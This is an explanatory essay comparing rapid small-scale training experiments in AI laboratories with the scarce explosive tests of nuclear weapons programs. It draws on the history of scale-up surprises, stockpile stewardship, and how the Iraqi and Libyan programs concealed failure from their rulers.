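# Fast experiments in machine learning and scarce tests in nuclear weapons programs

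## What is being compared, and why would the speed of feedback matter?

Nuclear weapons programs and artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories both commit large sums to a product before they know how well it will work, but they differ in how often they can test it. A state building a bomb may explode only a handful of devices, or none. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), counts Israel and Pakistan as successes, although both allegedly had usable weapons without a test. Pakistan did not test one until 1998. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, an experiment can take only minutes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used language models so small that each trains in under an hour on a single chip.

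There are two rival views of what this difference does. One is that quick results expose failure early. A laboratory with a bad idea or an inflated claim runs into contrary evidence within days or weeks, while a weapons program can carry the same defect for years. The other is that quick results mislead, because the faults that matter appear only at full scale, and laboratories build few full-size models. AI would then share the nuclear difficulty, and many successes at small scale would hide it. Machine-learning researchers have a similar dispute. According to Lourie and colleagues, many researchers believe that conclusions from small models do not carry over to large ones. Lourie and colleagues disagree. They blame poorly chosen training settings for most of the failures and find small experiments informative once those settings are right.

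Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, uses the bomb as a reference case for AI. People foresaw the bomb's importance, and all five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop it, with very different results. Ord also warns that the comparison is limited because AI is not a weapon, the world is not on the brink of total war, and companies may do much of the work that states did then. Another difference, the frequency of trials, is relevant to management. Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, argues that badly managed states, above all those whose rulers overrule their scientists, tend to fail to build the bomb. Whether bad management hinders AI development in the same way is disputed.

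### Explosive tests and training runs

An explosive test is the detonation of a nuclear device to learn whether and how well it works. The official American list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), leaves out the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki because their purpose was to end a war. It gives four reasons for testing: to prove that a weapon works as designed (the aim of the first test, in New Mexico in July 1945), advance weapon design, determine a weapon's effects, and verify its safety.

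The same list includes more than 1,000 American tests between mid-1946 and September 1992, an average of over twenty a year. Tests are therefore scarce only for new nuclear weapons programs and those that have stopped testing. India, for example, exploded its first device in 1974 and its next in 1998.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. A training run is one continuous process of fitting those numbers. The model predicts the next token of some text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole body of training text. The loss is the model's average error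 in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. Hyperparameters are settings that people or other software choose before the run starts, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Lourie and colleagues calculate it with a common formula:

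compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

If developers enlarge the model and its training text at the same rate, compute grows with the square of the model's size. The smallest models in that study have 4 million parameters, and eight doublings bring them to roughly one billion. Each doubling of both model and text quadruples the compute, so one run at a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 65,536 (4^8) runs at 4 million. A billion parameters is still small for a commercial model.

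Developers train such models in stages. The first, pretraining, is the text prediction just described. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and the training process rewards it for good answers or completed work. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can do anything useful, so developers also score their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models.

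A full-scale run trains the model that a laboratory intends to use or release. A small-scale experiment is a much smaller training run, done to decide how to carry out the full-scale run. Laboratories often extrapolate from these experiments using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as model size, data or compute grows.

*autoresearch* (2026), software by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is an extreme case of the small kind of experiment, run by an AI agent. The agent changes the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, checks one error score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. That model was still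 fairly small, so the result is good evidence that the experiments are fast but no evidence that the improvements would work at full scale.

### Four properties of a trial

Research on industrial experiments offers criteria for comparing a bomb test with a five-minute training run. In *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (2011), Bohn and Lapré judge experiments by their speed, cost, fidelity, freedom from noise, and the quality of the ideas being tested. Thomke's list in *Accelerating Learning by Experimentation* (2014) also includes cost, feedback time and fidelity. Neither list includes who sees the result. A manufacturer improving its own process can mostly ignore that question, but it matters a great deal when the management itself is being examined.

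The resources each trial uses limit how many a program can run. Bohn and Lapré point out that the largest burden of an experiment is often the busy engineers and production capacity it ties up, rather than the money spent. For an AI laboratory the scarce capacity is compute, since chips that run experiments are not training the product. Even small trials can add up. Lourie and colleagues cite estimates that experiments, rather than the final training run, make up most of the expense of developing a model. Their own comparison of two model designs took more than 1,500 small runs and cost about as much as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

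Delay is the time from planning a trial to having an analyzed result, so it includes more than the run. If a researcher needs a day to plan a change and another to interpret the result, a five-minute run gives feedback every two days. Karpathy's agent comes close to five-minute feedback only because software also does the planning and analysis. Delay also differs from the interval between results. In the semiconductor plants that Bohn and Lapré describe, even a hurried experiment generally takes over a month, but a plant may have 50 under way at once, so results arrive much more often than monthly.

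Fidelity is how well a trial predicts the behavior of the full-size product. An aircraft maker can fly the aircraft, test a scale model in a wind tunnel, simulate the aircraft on a computer, or use equations to work out the strength of its materials. Each of these methods is generally cheaper, quicker and less noisy than the one before it, but loses some fidelity. Repeating a trial averages out noise but doesn't restore fidelity, because every run in the same wind tunnel omits the same things.

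Low-fidelity experiments can slow learning as well as waste effort. Factories at Bekaert, a large maker of steel wire, sometimes applied results from small laboratories at the company's central research facility. Bohn and Lapré report that, on average, those results slowed learning in full-scale manufacturing because the laboratories were too unlike plants with hundreds of interacting machines. Bekaert instead did most of its experiments on a special production line inside its home factory.

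In AIDS research, doctors could rely on a fast measurement because researchers had checked it against the slow outcome. The disease can take many years to follow infection, so trials that waited for symptoms were very slow. In the 1990s, researchers measured the amount of virus in blood samples that 1,600 patients had given ten years earlier and compared it with how long those patients had lived. Six-year survival was over 99 percent among patients with very little virus and 30 percent among those with a great deal. Controlled trials then confirmed that treatments which lowered the amount of virus also made progression to AIDS less likely. An AI laboratory can check its fast measurements against the slow outcome only as often as it completes a full-scale run.

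The last property is who sees the result. Seismographs in other countries can record the shock from a large explosive test, so rival governments learn something about it whether or not the testing state wants them to. Usually only a company's staff see the results of its small-scale experiments. Bengio and colleagues write that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and evaluate the most advanced models, particularly models that companies use only internally. Anyone with access can try a model once a company releases it, but the fastest feedback in AI comes earlier and is mostly private.

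Information helps only if it reaches people who will use it. During the Second World War, the British atomic program sent the United States its MAUD report, which was ahead of American theory. Lyman Briggs, the head of the American effort, filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. According to Ord, this came to light only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian working in the British program, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. The MAUD report was a theoretical study, but a test result can go unused in the same way.

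### How long a fault stays hidden

Simple arithmetic connects these properties to the question of exposure. Suppose a program has a fault, which could be a flawed design or a false report of progress, and every trial has the same chance of revealing it. With a chance of one in ten, it takes ten trials on average. If the fault enters just after a trial, then, leaving aside the time each trial itself takes:

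expected delay = interval between trials ÷ chance that each trial reveals the fault

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapons program holds an explosive test every three years, and each test has a 90 percent chance of revealing a fault. The expected delay is 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3 years. An AI laboratory makes one small run a week, and each run has a 2 percent chance of revealing a fault. Its expected delay is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 weeks. Each run is far less likely than a test to reveal the fault, but the laboratory makes about 156 runs in the time between two tests. It would lose its advantage only if the chance per run fell to about 0.6 percent.

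The delay could be much longer than that average. After two years of weekly runs, there would still be a 12 percent chance that the fault was undiscovered. If the manager who receives the results suppresses half of the bad ones, the weekly chance of discovery drops from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the expected delay doubles to 100 weeks.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every run has some chance of revealing the fault. Suppose half of all faults have a 4 percent chance of showing up in each small run, and the other half cannot show up in small models at all. The average chance per run is still 2 percent. Faults in the first group now take 25 weeks to find on average, but no number of small runs will reveal the rest. Sceptics of small-scale experiments have this situation in mind.

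For the invisible half, the delay again depends on the interval between full-scale runs. If the laboratory did one full-scale run a year, with a 90 percent chance of detection, it would wait a little over 13 months. If it did one every three years, it would wait 3.3 years, the same as the weapons program, no matter how many small experiments it ran in between.

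## How did nuclear programs learn with so few explosive tests?

The United States and the Soviet Union conducted more than four-fifths of all nuclear tests. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 1,054 American tests, including 28 conducted jointly with Britain. Newer nuclear states have conducted very few.

| Country | First test | Explosive tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,054 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 715 |
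| United Kingdom | 1952 | about 45 |
| France | 1960 | 210 |
| China | 1964 | about 45 |
| India | 1974 | 6 devices |
| Pakistan | 1998 | up to 6 devices |
| North Korea | 2006 | 6 |

Lists differ slightly, depending on whether they include small safety trials and whether they count several devices fired together as one test.

The American program also began with few tests. The United States conducted one in 1945, two in 1946, three in 1948 and no others before 1951. North Korea has conducted the same number, six, since 2006. In 1962 alone, the United States conducted 98. South Africa never tested a weapon, though *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) dates its first usable one to 1979, eight years after work began.

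### What one test takes

Most American tests took place underground in Nevada, and each was a construction project. Brookings' *Nuclear testing at the Nevada Test Site* describes how workers drilled a shaft 600 to 5,000 feet deep and lowered in a canister, up to 200 feet long, that held the device and instruments. They filled the hole with sand and gravel. Miles of cable connected the canister to recording stations on the surface. The explosion destroyed everything in the shaft, so the instruments had only an instant to send their measurements.

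Even a simple underground test, with one warhead in one shaft, could now cost more than $100 million. The Independent attributes that figure to Corey Hinderstein, a former senior official of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads. Tests cost less when they were routine and took place above ground. Officials estimated that ten shots planned in Nevada for the spring of 1953 would cost about $3 million each, excluding the nuclear material, or perhaps $35 million in today's money.

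Preparation time also depends on how recently a country has tested. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) puts the time needed to resume American testing at 24 to 36 months from a presidential decision. It cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study, which found that environmental, health and safety rules would cause more of that delay than technical work would. The Soviet Union ended a pause of almost three years in September 1961, and the United States resumed its own tests that same month. Planned tests could still be delayed, and bad weather caused more than 80 of the roughly 103 delays in five early Nevada series.

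### What stood in for explosions

The first explosion usually came years into a program. By MacKenzie's dates, development before the first test took about four years in the Soviet Union, five in Britain and in France, nine in China and ten in India. In those years scientists had to rely on calculation, what they could learn from other countries, and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

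Many of these experiments tested components. Engineers can test much of a weapon without any nuclear yield, the explosive energy released by a chain reaction. During the Second World War, the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the American bombs, ran such trials with inert material in place of plutonium. Its staff had to invent new instruments to record what happened. According to MacKenzie, the results were less reassuring than the mathematical model of the same process, so the trials were a useful check on the theory.

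Other experiments measured the nuclear materials themselves. Physicists built reactors, starting with one in Chicago in 1942 that produced almost no power. They also built laboratory assemblies in which a chain reaction only just sustains itself, and Los Alamos still runs experiments with such assemblies. *AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025) describes one from 2023 that ran at such low power that it needed no cooling system. Scientists combine the measurements with theory in data libraries, which they use in simulations to predict how materials will react.

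These libraries also have a transfer problem, because scientists have traditionally adjusted the data by hand to agree with particular experiments, and an adjustment that suits one experiment can be an error in another. The 2023 measurements indicated that the accepted value of one quantity was more than 10 percent too high. New libraries appear only about once every ten years, so such a mistake can last a long time even though the experiments are small and safe.

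Nuclear programs used calculations to connect the separate pieces of evidence. At Los Alamos a group of women, many of them married to the laboratory's scientists, spent weeks working through a mathematical model on hand-operated machines. Each did a single operation, such as multiplying or cubing. IBM punched-card machines arrived in April 1944, but the laboratory didn't entirely trust their results. By the late 1980s a typical American weapons code, the designers' term for a simulation program, had between 100,000 and a million lines.

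All these substitutes omit the explosion and test the parts separately. The first trial of a complete weapon, and the program's only explosive test of the war, was the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It used a plutonium device like the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki, a design the program doubted. Three weeks later, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, using a different and simpler design that had never been exploded. Los Alamos had tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts, and the country had enough enriched uranium for only one such bomb. The bomb worked, exploding with the force of 15,000 tons of TNT.

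### Strong physics or trained judgment

The untested uranium bomb is good evidence that strong theory let nuclear programs manage with few tests. By early 1943, before Los Alamos had done any work, the physicist Robert Serber could explain the basic idea of the bomb to new staff in five lectures. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, had expected a fission weapon, which gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei, to be only a tenth as effective as a chemical one. Physicists correctly calculated that it could be at least a thousand times as powerful.

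First tests in other countries also suggest that a working design does not require repeated explosions. MacKenzie finds that the first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded, although most of these programs had failures later. North Korea's first test, whose success outside experts dispute, took place after MacKenzie's book appeared. The successes are weaker evidence than they look, because a government can delay its first test until its scientists are confident, and programs that gave up before testing are missing from the count.

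The same physicists badly underestimated the work the bomb would need. Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, warned a colleague against joining Los Alamos, saying the design would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

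MacKenzie argues that weapons designers relied on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. MacKenzie and the sociologist Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers, who said that even their best codes left out major pieces of physics. One estimated that the codes explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. A forecast counted as "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it, and sometimes a code gave the right yield for reasons nobody understood.

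Each explosive test gave designers limited information. They could not put instruments where they most wanted measurements, inside the device, because the device would then not work. They mostly measured the combined result of everything that happened over a very short time. Several models could match that result and still give different predictions for an untested weapon, so designers needed an intuition for which parts of a code to trust. They said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s, the United States had about 50 to 70 good designers.

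Laboratories also used tests to train and rank designers. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who began fieldwork at the Livermore laboratory in California in 1987, writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that designers served their apprenticeship through tests, which also maintained the laboratory's hierarchy. Air Force Magazine (2000) calls tests the "crucial audition period" for designers. Few designers got the chance, and one told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule. This selection may have improved management as well as weapons, because an explosion gave a laboratory evidence about a designer that did not come from the designer's superiors.

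When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, staff with the right clearances could read the data and diagrams that Los Alamos had produced. These documents were evidently not enough. Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, were embarrassing failures, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the supporting tower standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955. But it had also chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so inexperience was not the only possible cause of the failures.

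The Soviet program tried to copy the American plutonium bomb, using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. But much of the four years went into building an atomic industry from nothing, which any country would have had to do, however good its designers.

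The designers' testimony calls for some caution. MacKenzie points out that some of it was part of a campaign against a test ban, and that some may have been an attempt by a threatened profession to justify itself. The designers also spoke mainly about advanced American weapons, which competition and military demand had pushed toward "the cliff", their term for a region where a small change in conditions can ruin the result. One source said that much of the physics of larger and cruder weapons is "quite forgiving".

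This distinction reconciles most of the evidence. Theory and component trials may be enough for a program that wants a basic bomb, because it can leave wide margins, but a program that wants the lightest and most efficient weapon gives up those margins and needs many explosions to find the limits. The American record fits this account. In Nukewatch's *Nuclear Tests Have Changed, but They Never Really Stopped*, Gusterson estimates that almost all American tests were for developing new designs and very few checked whether existing weapons still worked. According to MacKenzie's sources, between 10 and 30 percent were experiments to improve understanding of the physics. The superpowers' thousands of tests are therefore a poor guide to how many a first bomb requires.

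### Three failures of transfer

The American program had strong theory but still met surprises when it moved to larger scale. In early 1944, Los Alamos was planning a plutonium bomb with the same simple type of design as the uranium bomb. The laboratory had studied only tiny samples of plutonium made in cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator. Measurements of these samples suggested that the design would work.

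In the spring of 1944, scientists found that plutonium from a reactor differed from the cyclotron samples. They had expected it to contain more of a heavier form of the element, but not that this form would give off so many stray neutrons, the particles that set off fission. A bomb of the planned design would probably have begun its chain reaction too early and largely failed. Los Alamos abandoned the design in July, and Oppenheimer had to be talked out of resigning.

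Recovery took a year, from the decision in July 1944 to the Trinity test in July 1945. The laboratory shifted its effort to a harder design that had been a secondary option, and it reorganized and hired heavily to make that design work. It also had the uranium bomb, which the discovery did not affect. Ord describes how the United States developed both bombs and tried every method of separating uranium in parallel. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, but after the discovery it gave the program a fallback in case the harder design failed.

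The sample that revealed the problem came from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had started in November 1943 and was far smaller than the production reactors then under construction at Hanford, Washington. The program therefore learned of the problem months before Hanford had made any plutonium and more than a year before anyone exploded a bomb. If the program had gone straight from cyclotron samples to full production, it would have had much less time to change course.

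The same pilot plant had shown no sign of the next problem. Hanford's first large reactor started on the night of 26 September 1944 and ran as expected for a few hours. Then its power began to fall, although the operators had changed nothing, and by the following evening the chain reaction had stopped. The next day the chain reaction resumed, but the power fell again.

Small reactors had shown that a chain reaction could run steadily under control, but at far lower power than the 250 million watts planned for Hanford. The Chicago reactor of 1942 had run at no more than about 200 watts, and the Oak Ridge reactor at up to about 4 million. At Hanford's power, a form of xenon gas produced by fission builds up fast enough to absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The reactor recovers as the gas decays over several hours. At lower power the effect had been too weak for anyone to notice.

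The diagnosis took only about two days. The physicist John Wheeler, who had earlier considered whether by-products might interfere with a reactor, compared the timing of the decline and recovery with the known decay rates of fission products and identified xenon as the cause. Physicists near Chicago then found the same effect in a small research reactor when they ran it at full power for longer than usual. A small trial could therefore have revealed the fault beforehand if someone had thought to run the reactor that long at full power.

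Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had included about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' calculations required, so the operators could overcome the loss of neutrons by loading fuel into the spare channels. The reactor reached its intended power in February 1945, a little over four months after its first start. Without the spare channels, DuPont would probably have had to rebuild this reactor and two others of the same design.

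The 1954 surprise involved a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. This fusion begins only once the fission explosion is under way, so designers could not test the whole process at small scale. In November 1952 they had exploded a hydrogen device with a yield of about 10 megatons (equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT), but it weighed about 82 tons and was useless as a weapon. They forecast a yield of about 6 megatons for the first test of a deliverable version.

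The test, named Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954 and yielded 15 megatons. The forecast had left out a nuclear reaction that supplied much of the energy. The error became obvious within seconds, in a full-scale explosion in the open air. Fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik, partly because the wind had changed, and American forces evacuated them over the next few days. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. Many of the crew fell ill and one died.

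The American weapons program recovered in less than four weeks and held the next test of the series on 27 March. The remote site and the large danger zone around it protected the program but not the people living downwind. The inhabitants of Rongelap could not return until 1957. The designers' yield forecasts also missed widely in both directions within about five weeks. The 27 March test, like the one before it, gave more than twice the expected yield, while Livermore's first hydrogen bomb, tested in the same series in early April, gave less than a tenth of what its designers had predicted.

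The program had to pay for safeguards before it knew which faults it would meet. Spare fuel channels helped against xenon, where a second bomb design would not have, but they were no help against an excessive yield. Even the wartime effort, which had enough money for several kinds of safeguards, made some bad choices. It stopped pursuing centrifuges for separating uranium, and Ord notes that after the war small teams built centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as the methods it had kept.

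### Simulation after 1992

The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, at first temporarily. The moratorium allowed up to 15 more tests to prepare the stockpile for a permanent ban. In May 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the directors of the weapons laboratories to argue for holding these tests and three independent physicists to argue against. Gusterson has interviewed ten people who attended. According to the Institute for Advanced Study essay, late on the second day of the meeting one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. The United States did not hold any of the 15 tests.

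The result was a program called stockpile stewardship, which combines simulation on very large computers with experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by 2015. At Hinderstein's price of $100 million for a simple test, $8 billion would pay for 80 tests a year, although the budget covers much more than simulation. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 subcritical experiments since 1992. These use nuclear material but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

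Results from old tests connect the simulations to real weapons. Designers cannot derive some quantities in a code from theory, so they estimate them from test data. They simulate a device that the United States has already exploded, compare the predicted yield with the measured one, and adjust the code. They then repeat this with other tests. MacKenzie's interviewees said that nobody used a new code until it could reproduce earlier results. A simulation of an aging warhead is thus partly an extrapolation from explosions before October 1992.

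This method works best for weapons similar to those already tested. A code that matches every past test can still be wrong about a weapon that differs from all of them. For this reason Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who supported a test ban, wanted the laboratories to replace old weapons with copies of proven designs. Under stewardship they refurbish the weapons instead, and the designs gradually change. Exact copies are also hard to make, because the people who made the originals retire, suppliers close, and batches of material vary slightly. According to one account of weapons production quoted by MacKenzie, the documentation was never exact enough to guarantee an identical product.

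Before the moratorium, the weapons laboratories warned that designers' judgment could deteriorate within three to five years without tests, as they believed had begun to happen during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961. More than three decades later, the laboratory directors still assess the stockpile every year. When Gusterson last visited Livermore, designers expressed great confidence in the weapons because their experiments, computer codes and colleagues' opinions agreed. That agreement is real evidence, but the three sources are not independent, because the same small community runs the experiments, writes the codes and trains the colleagues. One retired designer had earlier compared a novice using a code to a drunk driver, because both are wrongly sure of their judgment.

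The codes have had one public check outside the conditions covered by past tests. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore built for stewardship, tries to produce fusion in a tiny capsule. Its former director predicted that by late 2012 it would reach ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. That year, the Department of Energy reported that the laser's shots were producing less energy than the simulations had predicted. The facility didn't reach ignition until December 2022, ten years late. The miss shows that experts with excellent computers and a long record of tests can be too confident when they move beyond that record. It doesn't mean that the stockpile is unreliable, because conditions in the capsule differ from those in a warhead.

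In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume "immediately". An underground explosion in Nevada that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Opponents of a return to testing argue that it would help rivals more than the United States. The specialists Losey (2025) consulted for *Experts* expected other countries to follow and use the opportunity to catch up. An analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service makes the same case about Russia and China, which have held fewer tests and have weaker computational tools. A new nuclear program is in a much worse position than either country, because its scientists can write a simulation but have few or no explosions of their own to check it against.

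## How long could a failing nuclear program hide its failure?

A program that has never exploded a nuclear device can still claim to be close to a bomb, and some have done so for years. Hymans counts seventeen dedicated nuclear weapons projects, meaning those that began with a clear decision by the state's top leaders to build a bomb. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a published discussion of Hymans's book, the reviewer Michael Chase lists how each country fared.

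| Project began | Succeeded | Failed | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India) | none | about 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 3 (South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea) | 6 (Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq, Syria) | about 17 years |

The seventeenth project, Iran's, was still undecided in 2013. Later programs should have had an easier time, since much of the science was public by then and some of the equipment was for sale. If the starting date made no difference, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes is about 1 in 95. The average durations are less certain, because the 17-year figure comes from just three projects, those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa's was fairly quick, so the average for the other two was longer than 17 years.

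### From weak institutions to stalled work

Hymans attributes the slowdown to the kind of state trying to build the bomb. Most of the early projects belonged to what the sociologist Max Weber called legal-rational states, where rules and professional norms discourage politicians from overruling technical staff. Most of the later ones belonged to neopatrimonial states, where rulers govern through personal loyalty instead of rules and professional standards. Such a ruler can easily interfere in technical decisions, and officials expect him to. The more he wants a bomb, the more he tends to interfere.

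In this account, interference does so much damage because the work depends on the willing cooperation of many highly trained people. They need ample resources, control over their own work, and an emotional commitment to the goal, which usually comes from national pride. Rulers who manage by appealing to greed and fear destroy that control and commitment, however much money they spend. Staff stop thinking of themselves as professionals, and officials avoid decisions and shift blame. The work stalls, and eventually the ruler loses interest. Hymans (2012) therefore argues in *Botching the Bomb* that analysts who blame failure on a ruler's weak commitment have reversed cause and effect.

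Hymans's argument explains why a project would stall better than it explains why nobody would find out. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, deals more directly with what the ruler knew. Dictators such as Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya weakened state institutions so that no rival could use them. That left them without anyone able to plan or review a complicated technical project, and they knew nothing about nuclear science themselves. Most of the time the scientists ran the programs without interference and told the ruler only what they chose to. Both accounts start from weak institutions, but Hymans argues that the usual result was too much control, while Braut-Hegghammer argues that it was too little.

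### Iraq, 1981 to 1991

Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in June 1981. The country's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was then under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. After the attack, Saddam released him and put him in charge of a secret weapons project. Hymans says the project went well for a while because the attack had stirred the scientists' national pride, but Braut-Hegghammer finds little progress. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 but did not say what it would be, which made it hard for anyone to check halfway whether they were on course.

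By April 1987, the leaders of Iraq's nuclear program knew it was behind schedule. *Unclear Physics* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programs, describes the meeting at which Jafar presented a quarterly report to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. The project had put most of its resources into one method of enriching uranium, and pilot trials of that method were still giving unreliable results. Jafar concluded that the project could not meet its deadline. One commissioner asked whether anyone would tell Saddam. The group discussed it for hours, in what senior participants later called the most stressful meeting of the program, and did not tell him.

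When the scientists could no longer deny the delays, they blamed an agency run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam responded by giving Kamel the nuclear program. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013) dates Kamel's takeover to May 1987. If that is right, Saddam learned within weeks of the April meeting that the project was late, but the scientists gave him a misleading explanation.

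Kamel's management also led to a false forecast. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the work on centrifuges (spinning machines that enrich uranium), how soon the first one would run. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, so he said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. According to Hymans, the team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test run. This small test showed almost at once that the schedule was impossible.

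The false reports continued until the war. The Associated Press (2003) reported the account of Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi scientist who copied Jafar's secret papers to an optical disc in 1991. Khadduri found among them a 1990 report to Saddam whose clever wording could have convinced a reader that Iraq had made a couple of kilograms of enriched uranium, when it had made a couple of grams. In the autumn of 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, Kamel falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. Saddam received misleading accounts over at least three and a half years.

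Foreign governments first missed Iraq's nuclear project and then overestimated it. Hymans says that Western intelligence services and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, did not know about the project until they found it at the end of the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors then found large, well-equipped secret sites, and many observers concluded that Iraq had been months from a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA judged that Iraq could not have made one from its own material before 1994. Fear that Iraq had secretly revived the project still contributed to the American decision to invade in 2003.

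Scholars still disagree about how badly the program was failing. Hymans thinks even the IAEA overrated it, because Iraq had spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium, and the program's staff were exhausted and divided. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program had begun to make progress under Kamel and would most likely have produced a weapon in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. On that view, the reports concealed a delay of several years in a program that could still have succeeded. Either way, the people running the trials knew about the trouble long before Saddam did.

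### Libya, 1970s to 2003

Libya's failure was more obvious and lasted longer. Gaddafi dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s. The country had too few trained people, so it hired foreigners, including many Egyptians. Some of the Egyptians went on strike during a conflict between Libya and Egypt in 1977. Scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with no results. Braut-Hegghammer describes staff who often did not come to work, and a research reactor whose pipes clogged with sand because nobody could filter the cooling water.

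In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology. Six years later Libya had made almost no progress, and on 19 December 2003 it announced that it was giving up the program. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) reports that Libya then let international officials inspect ten nuclear sites it had never disclosed. Hymans notes that inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

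Libya's centrifuges were in a warehouse, and anyone with access and basic competence could have seen in an afternoon, without any test, that they were not running. Some of the staff left equipment packed because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Gaddafi knew that his scientists reported selectively. Braut-Hegghammer says that Gaddafi and Saddam both tried to compensate with extra controls on their scientists, with mixed results. Foreigners could easily mistake purchases for progress, and an American commission that reviewed the case in 2005 warned intelligence analysts not to assume that a state that can buy the parts can make them work.

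### China under Nie Rongzhen

China is a hard case for the theory because it built its bomb while poor, isolated and ruled by the domineering Mao Zedong. It exploded its first device in 1964, three years ahead of its original target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who led the project and put professional skill ahead of political reliability. Nie liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant," meaning a servant of the experts.

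The timing mattered because Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and officials sent scientists in other programs to work on pig farms. If Nie had finished the bomb in 1967, the original target, the upheaval would have disrupted his project too, as it badly disrupted China's nuclear submarine project. Comparing the two projects is useful because the country and ruler were the same but the degree of political interference differed.

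This comparison covers only two projects, and they differed in other ways. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, points out that China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two decades to complete even after Mao, when institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to get. Kampani also thinks the Chinese bomb project suffered more political interference than Iraq's did. If so, Nie's professional organization mattered more than the absence of political interference.

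### Objections to the theory

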